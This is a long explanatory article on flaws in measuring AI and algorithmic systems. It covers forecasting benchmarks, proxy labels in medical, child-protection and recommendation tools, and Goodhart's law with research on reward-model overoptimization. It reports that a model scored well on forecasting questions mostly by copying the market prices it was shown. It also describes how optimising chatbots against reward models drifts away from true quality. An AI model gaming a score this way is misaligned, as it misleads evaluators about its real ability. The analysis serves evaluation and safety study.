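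where C is the average Brier score of the market prices, 0.0769 in August 2026. For example, FRI's human comparison group is a set of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, they had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score was therefore −0.0173, and their index was 75.6.

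Giving entrants the market price made it easy to copy. In October 2025, the AI model that scored best on market questions was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, even though several newer models had entered since. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. They pointed out that it could have done even better by looking up the current price, because the one in its prompt was about ten days old.

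### What a copier would score

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a system would score on market questions if it only repeated the price. The table compares this with some actual scores from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| FRI's own models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
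| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| System from Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Always answering 50% would score 50, so FRI's models showed almost no forecasting skill on these questions without the price. They scored much higher when given the price, but would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might think the models were fairly good forecasters.

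Dominus also tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test uses FRI's adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the market price on the due date. Entrants were shown an older price, and one that copied it would score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price on average. With enough questions, that entrant could count as significantly worse than the market, so Dominus overstates the result in describing it as losing to the price the entrants were shown. A fairer comparison is with an entrant that copies the price in its prompt. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that copier, though this count ignores sampling error.

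When Dominus asked about the stricter standard, FRI defended it by saying that tournament entrants have tools, so the price on the due date is the right comparison. That seems reasonable for a system that can search the web, since it could look up a recent price before submitting.

Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the due-date price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out first. The argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were FRI's comparison group from the start. FRI singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and the highest of hundreds of scores is probably partly due to luck.

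A system can be less accurate than the market price and still be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded markets, but combining the two did better than the consensus alone. Suppose the price's average squared error is 0.010, the system's is 0.020, and the errors are unrelated. Giving the price two-thirds of the weight and the system one-third would reduce the error to about 0.0067. A system that only copies the price can't improve it. An operator who already has the price should therefore check how much a system adds to it. Neither the system's closeness to the price nor its leaderboard rank shows this.

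### Comparisons with people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. For the top system, Cassi's, the test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41, which means only that the test found no clear difference. Cassi's system was also the first named one to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, but the institute said the evidence favoured parity over an AI lead.

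Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. FRI has to estimate how the two would compare on the same questions, and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time.

The company also argues that the test did not show superforecasters at their best. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says they had to answer many questions in little time and without teams, although research has found they do better in teams. It adds that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset question to expect, and that the company's clients mostly need more than a yes/no probability.

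Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these arguments, but several are sound. Its complaint about copying also applies to some extent to the superforecasters, who saw the market prices too. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates. By its account, an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market trackers, while superforecasters beat both. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters held at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. By itself, this is weak evidence that the superforecasters were better. If the market was at 92%, 100% was the better forecast only if the true chance was above 96%, and one cut isn't enough to tell whether it was.

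The published index can also make forecasters look worse when their forecasts haven't changed. The superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026 and 75.6 by August, with the same forecasts and the same adjusted score. Their index fell because the average difficulty of the question pool, C in the formula, had risen by 37%.

FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared people and bots on the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals finished ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

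### Testing on the past

An evaluator can also avoid the wait by running a backtest, which means asking a system about past events while trying to keep it from learning the results. Paleka and colleagues show that this is hard.

The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator reused the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator could have known the answer by 2025 only if it was no. A system could infer this from the date of the test, without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of problem.

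Questions written from old news stories have a similar fault, because news stories mostly report things that happened. On one set of four-option questions, a small language model from 2021 got up to 80% right with no access to news, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Paleka and colleagues think the model had learned patterns in how the questions were written.

Search engines can also leak information from the future. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date became prominent in US politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some pages have the wrong date, and a search engine may rank old pages using what people found important later. A model's training data can leak information too, because it may include material from after the official cutoff date.

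Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models without web access to estimate the probability of events from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that had resolved before its training cutoff, but only 44% of those that resolved later.

The leakage also exaggerated the advantage of large commercial models over small ones. On all 208 questions in the main set, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 36% worse than the large models' average. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, it was only 9% worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, although Douven cautions that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking.

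Leakage can also favour the market. The market's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, compared with 0.266 for the average of the models' forecasts, but those prices reflected news up to when the market closed. Douven therefore compared each model with the price at that model's training cutoff. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

The match was imperfect for questions nobody had traded on by the cutoff. For those, Douven used the opening price, which someone might have set after the cutoff with newer information. Leaving out these questions changed the range only to between 1.40 and 2.68. The models may have known some of the outcomes, so the market's real lead could be larger.

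But every model in the main set scored worse than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. The models therefore forecast very badly from memory, and the result is weak evidence about systems that can search for current news, like those at the top of ForecastBench.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed any possible answer by the test date. They also suggest limiting searches to sources with reliable dates. These precautions reduce leakage but can't rule it out. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat backtests as conclusive evidence that AI has matched superforecasters.

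### When the winner takes the prize

A contest can reward the wrong forecasts even when it uses real outcomes and a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who wants to finish first may care more about the chance of an exceptional score than about the expected score.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. Before the series starts, a hidden fair coin determines whether heads or tails will have a two-thirds chance on every flip. The contestants must forecast all the flips in advance, so the honest forecast for each one is 50%. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ranking.

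| Forecast of heads | Average Brier score if the flips favour heads | If they favour tails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but will almost certainly lose a long contest, because one of the other two forecasters will have guessed the hidden coin correctly. A presidential election can act as the hidden coin when many questions depend on who wins. A bot that treats one result as certain could top the rankings half the time and score terribly otherwise.

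The winner of a 2022 contest said he deliberately chose his answers to improve his chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do anything similar. But a developer who tries many bots and keeps the highest scorer may select an overconfident one without meaning to.

This matters because people increasingly cite contest results as evidence of AI's ability. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Three high places are better evidence than one, unless the AIs made the same forecasts.

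Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess about an election can't decide every result. They also recommend having the final system trade on real markets, where a system that copies the market price would have no edge. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. It also mentions a developer at another AI forecasting company who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in that market's history, and the best returns among many traders will include some very lucky ones.

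### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

An evaluator can find some errors without an outcome or a market price. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a government will fall this year and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will survive. A trader could sell the system two contracts for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the government falls and one that pays $1 if it survives. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way.

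The contradiction also guarantees a worse Brier score than forecasting 50% both times. Whatever happens, the two squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52 rather than 0.50. The evaluator therefore knows before the outcome that the system has made an avoidable error, though not which forecast is further from the truth.

Other checks work the same way. An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December. The chance that a party wins an election and then raises taxes should equal its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that it raises taxes if it wins. If a system forecasts 50% and 60% for those two chances, its forecast for the combined event should be 30%, and a forecast of 40% would be inconsistent with the other two.

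This last check involves a conditional forecast, which is particularly hard to score by outcomes because the condition may never come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

In 2024, Paleka and several co-authors built an automated set of consistency checks for language models. They found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. The checks are therefore useful for quick comparisons, but the correlation doesn't show that making a system more consistent would make it more accurate. A system that gives a 10% chance to an event and a 90% chance to its opposite is consistent, even if the event is almost certain to happen. A system that copies market prices would also do well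 on the checks if those prices were consistent with one another.

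## Which deployed systems were given the wrong target from the start?

Some developers have trained and scored AI systems on a quantity that doesn't measure what the systems were meant to predict. Hospitals, local governments and websites have then used those systems to make decisions about large numbers of people. A model's label is the quantity it learns to predict, and predicting the wrong label more accurately doesn't fix the problem.

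### Health-care costs

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

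The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care over the following year. Cost looked like a reasonable target because sicker patients generally cost more, insurance claims record costs well, and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it too scored them on how well they predicted costs.

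On that measure, the algorithm treated Black and White patients almost equally. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But diagnoses and test results showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

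The algorithm did not use race as an input. The difference came from using cost as the label. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted costs accurately would tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles that may have reduced spending on Black patients, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

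In the study's best-known result, a simulation that removed this bias raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. No working algorithm could do this, because it requires knowing how sick each patient will turn out to be.

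A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
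| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer who looked only at the costs column would have chosen the model trained on total cost.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each level of risk score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

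Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out in October 2019, the researchers and the manufacturer still only hoped to include the improvement in a future version.

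The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. Doctors can record only the conditions they have diagnosed, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate how sick they were. Even a perfect measure of sickness would not show whether the programme helps the sickest patients most, though health systems generally assume that it does.

### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, so an alarm that alerts clinicians before they notice sepsis themselves could save lives. Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records software, built the Epic Sepsis Model to provide that alarm. The model calculates a new risk score for each hospital patient every 15 to 20 minutes.

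To train its sepsis model, Epic had to label which past patients had sepsis and when it began. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. But hospitals bill in different ways, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although the goal was to alert them before they did. The billing and treatment records were convenient, and every definition of sepsis was open to dispute. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic later said that the definition it now uses did not exist when it developed the first model.

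Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, used a clinical definition of sepsis instead of Epic's and got 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time.

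Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Study co-author Karandeep Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, since they were measured against different definitions of sepsis and its onset.

A model can also score well under a good definition of sepsis by picking up what clinicians already suspect. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The Epic model uses antibiotics as an input, so its next score rises. At 2:55, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would credit the model with a warning almost an hour early, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. Researchers call this label leakage. Such a model partly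 copies the clinicians, so it will tend to miss the patients they miss.

This timing is realistic. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before patients met the sepsis criteria. In 85% of sepsis hospitalisations, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore scored the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in three ways, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

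| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model was useless in the period when clinicians most needed help. The 0.87 in the first row looks excellent, but it includes predictions made after the patients had developed sepsis.

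Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model, partly because the record contains less information. Among patients who developed sepsis, the median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used information such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall of 0.09 reflects how much harder the earlier task is, the added difficulty accounts for more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15.

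These results came from one medical centre, and the model has done better elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in external evaluations.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a new label based on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can also train the new model on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

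That is a large improvement, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The evaluation also left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the model's early scores unreliable without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version.

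Another 2026 evaluation suggests that the new version may still depend on clinicians' suspicions in some hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently in nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a US health system, so its scores could not influence treatment. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. This did not fall when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance to 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules.

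The new label can also miss patients who have sepsis. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model had correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody treated, the evaluation would have recorded a false alarm.

Sepsis-3 may also put the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that predicted the onset three hours ahead would look useful in an evaluation, but its warning would come four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics. Eight cases is a small sample, though, and these decisions are easier to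 make on paper than on a busy ward.

### Arrests and child removals

Official records have a similar problem when they capture only part of what an agency cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence during the year. The police arrest 20 of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate residents of the second as twice as risky, and its predictions will match the arrest records.

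Child protection agencies face a harder version of this problem because much abuse and neglect is never discovered. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on calls to its child protection hotline. The tool gives call screeners a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether the county should investigate. The goal is to find children at risk of serious harm, but the tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years.

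The tool's developers chose this label because removal is a serious step that usually follows evidence of danger, and the county records it. A court is also involved in the decision, so the tool isn't simply learning to predict what the hotline staff will do. But removal still depends on which families the authorities investigate and how they judge them. Poor families also appear more in the public records that the tool uses, because they rely more on public services.

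The developers also checked the scores against an outcome that child protection workers do not control. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model for Screening Child Maltreatment Referrals*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) linked the scores to hospital records. Children with the highest scores visited hospital for injuries at about three times the rate of children with low scores. The scores were unrelated to cancer treatment, which suggests that they didn't just reflect how often children went to hospital.

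This is good evidence that the tool detects some real danger. It is weaker evidence about neglect, which is more common than physical abuse in US child protection cases and often leaves no injury. It also doesn't show whether two families with the same score are equally dangerous to their children, the comparison that exposed the fault in the health-cost algorithm.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. We can't tell from that difference whether the label is biased, because nobody knows the true rates of maltreatment. The original tool also predicted whether someone would call the hotline about the same child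 again, an even less reliable sign of harm, since a hostile neighbour can call repeatedly. The developers dropped that prediction in a later version.

### Clicks and watch time

Companies that recommend videos or posts online say they want to show users things the users value. They usually measure this by what people click on, watch or reply to. These data are plentiful, arrive within seconds and reflect what people actually do. But people also click on misleading headlines and reply to posts that annoy them.

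YouTube used to rank videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so in 2012 it gave priority to watch time instead. An hour that someone regrets adds as much watch time as an hour they enjoyed, so YouTube later began surveying viewers about how satisfied they were.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm of Twitter, now called X, with the most recent tweets from accounts users followed. In February 2023, they asked 806 users to rate tweets of both kinds from their own feeds. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% of the recent ones.

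Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement had some value as a proxy, but they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced angry and hostile content but risked showing people fewer posts from the other political side. What people say they want is also only a proxy for what is good for them, and the same problem arises when chatbots are trained on approval ratings. The study covered one platform in early 2023, and the platform's ranking system has changed since.

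### What exposed the gaps

Better scores on the original labels would not have revealed these problems. A perfect cost predictor would still have passed over sick patients whose care was cheap, and a perfect predictor of clinicians' orders would have given clinicians no new information. Researchers found the gaps by comparing the systems with something outside the label, such as blood tests, the time of a doctor's first order or users' own ratings. In Allegheny County, the same kind of check partly supported the tool. Most of these comparisons needed no new measurements because the hospitals already had the test results and order times in their records.

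## Why does a score stop tracking the goal when it is optimised?

The health-cost algorithm and the first sepsis model had the wrong target from the day their developers chose the labels. But a score can also start as a fair guide to the goal and get worse because people use it to choose or reward things, as central banks found with the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional effects usually just make the score too optimistic, while the other three can make further optimisation harmful.

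### Selecting for luck

Suppose an operator tests 1,000 candidate systems and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate can get a high score by being good, by being lucky, or both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two, which for means of zero is

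expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of a high score is luck. The table shows the average result for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates tested | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Value if the operator could choose by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
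| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

This is the regressional mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact metric. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score is twice its true value, and the difference grows as the operator tests more candidates. But the winner's true value also rises in every row, so testing more candidates still helps. An operator who knows the two variances can correct for the luck, in this case by halving the score.

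### Rare, enormous errors

That reassuring result depends on the errors being normal. Normal errors are light-tailed, so very large ones are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases, so enormous errors occasionally occur.

Suppose true values are still normally distributed, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The operator now accepts every candidate whose score reaches a threshold.

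| Lowest accepted score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold from 4 to 10 makes the accepted candidates worse. At 100, they are hardly better than a candidate picked at random, whose average value is zero. If the errors are normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value of about 5 and an error of about 5. But if they are heavy-tailed, it is far more likely to come from an ordinary value and one huge error.

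*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the average true value among cases scoring above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

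Light-tailed errors don't help much if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for middling ones, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling candidates with large positive errors. The true value of these candidates is at most one standard deviation above the mean, however high their scores.

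The researchers also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train chatbots. Both models' scores looked roughly normally distributed on most of the samples, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the researchers measured scores rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

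### Outside the familiar range

The extremal mechanism involves cases so unusual that the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above its design limit. Suppose a port ranks past storms by gauge reading to find the ones most likely to damage its cranes. The ranking may work well for ordinary gales but fail for hurricanes, the storms the port most wants to identify. Averaging several gauges of the same design would reduce random errors but not this systematic one.

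An analyst can cause the same problem by fitting a straight line to data from a narrow range. The line may be nearly right within that range, but anyone who uses it to search for the highest possible value will end up far outside the range.

### Changing the thing being measured

Causal effects arise when someone intervenes to change the world instead of choosing among existing options. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Even if the model is completely accurate, building many windmills in one place will slow the wind there, and the model will no longer apply. The heart drugs in the CAST trial, which steadied heartbeats without saving lives, also failed for a causal reason.

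Adversarial effects require a second party with goals of its own. Braganza gives an example from colonial Hanoi in his University of Bonn interview. The French government paid residents for each rat tail they handed in, and people soon saw rats without tails running through the city. The catchers had presumably released them to breed. Some residents even set up rat farms. (Manheim and Garrabrant tell a similar story about cobras in India, but they are careful to call it "supposed".)

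A rat tail was good evidence of a dead rat until the reward gave people a reason to collect tails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases in which a second party already has its own aims and prepares for a measure it knows someone else will use. In both cases, data from before anyone had a reason to influence the measure may be little help in predicting how it will perform afterwards.

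### Effort moves to what people measure

A reward can do harm even if nobody cheats. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a client hires a contractor for two tasks but can measure only one of them. The value of the work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, so the work is worthless if either task gets no hours.

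For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work ten hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between two tasks. The client asks for five hours on each, which gives a value of 25. The client then adds a bonus for each hour spent on the measured task. The contractor now works 14 hours, all on the measured task, so the measured output nearly triples while the value falls to zero.

In this case, paying no bonus is better than paying even a small one. This result assumes that an hour on either task is equally tiring, that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, and that the client cannot measure the second task. If doing one task made the other easier, a bonus for the measured task could increase the effort on both.

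*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who write contracts, since both have to turn what they want into a formal structure that guides another agent's behaviour. An AI system doesn't get tired or need payment, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the contractor's limited effort with limited resources. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a system maximises a proxy that includes only some of them.

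Their example is a company that ranks posts on a website and cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. The system's proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

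| Stage | Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the company gains because ad revenue and engagement were too low. Later, the system keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being even though the company loses more than it gains. If the system settles at a final state, it must have driven every attribute outside the proxy to its lowest possible level, because otherwise it could have raised the proxy further by taking more from them.

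That proof assumes that increasing any attribute always uses more resources, that increasing any attribute in the proxy always raises the proxy, and that the system keeps optimising until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true value can fall below any level you choose. This second result requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that gains in other attributes cannot keep the total acceptable if one attribute falls forever.

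### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured when a chatbot's answers stop improving as its reward-model score rises. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies. They could then optimise the chatbot against a proxy as hard as they liked and check the gold score at every step.

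The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that it produces answers with higher proxy scores. For both methods, they measured how far optimisation had moved the model using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in this case over the model's possible answers before and after optimisation. If d is the square root of that divergence, the curves they fitted were

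best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The starting model has a gold score of zero, α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly those gains disappear. Both coefficients depend on the reward model. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At a d of 5, which would take about 200 billion answers, the chosen answers would be no better than unselected ones.

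Researchers can usually find some curve that fits data they already have, so Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on larger values of n than they had used to choose it. They chose it using values up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to 60,000. They were less confident about the reinforcement-learning formula near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

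Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores and less decline. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the start. The researchers compared only two language model sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

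Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because under the first formula in this section the gold score should always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think extremal effects were mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might learn to reward length and keep doing so after answers had become too long. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the errors depended on the true value. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

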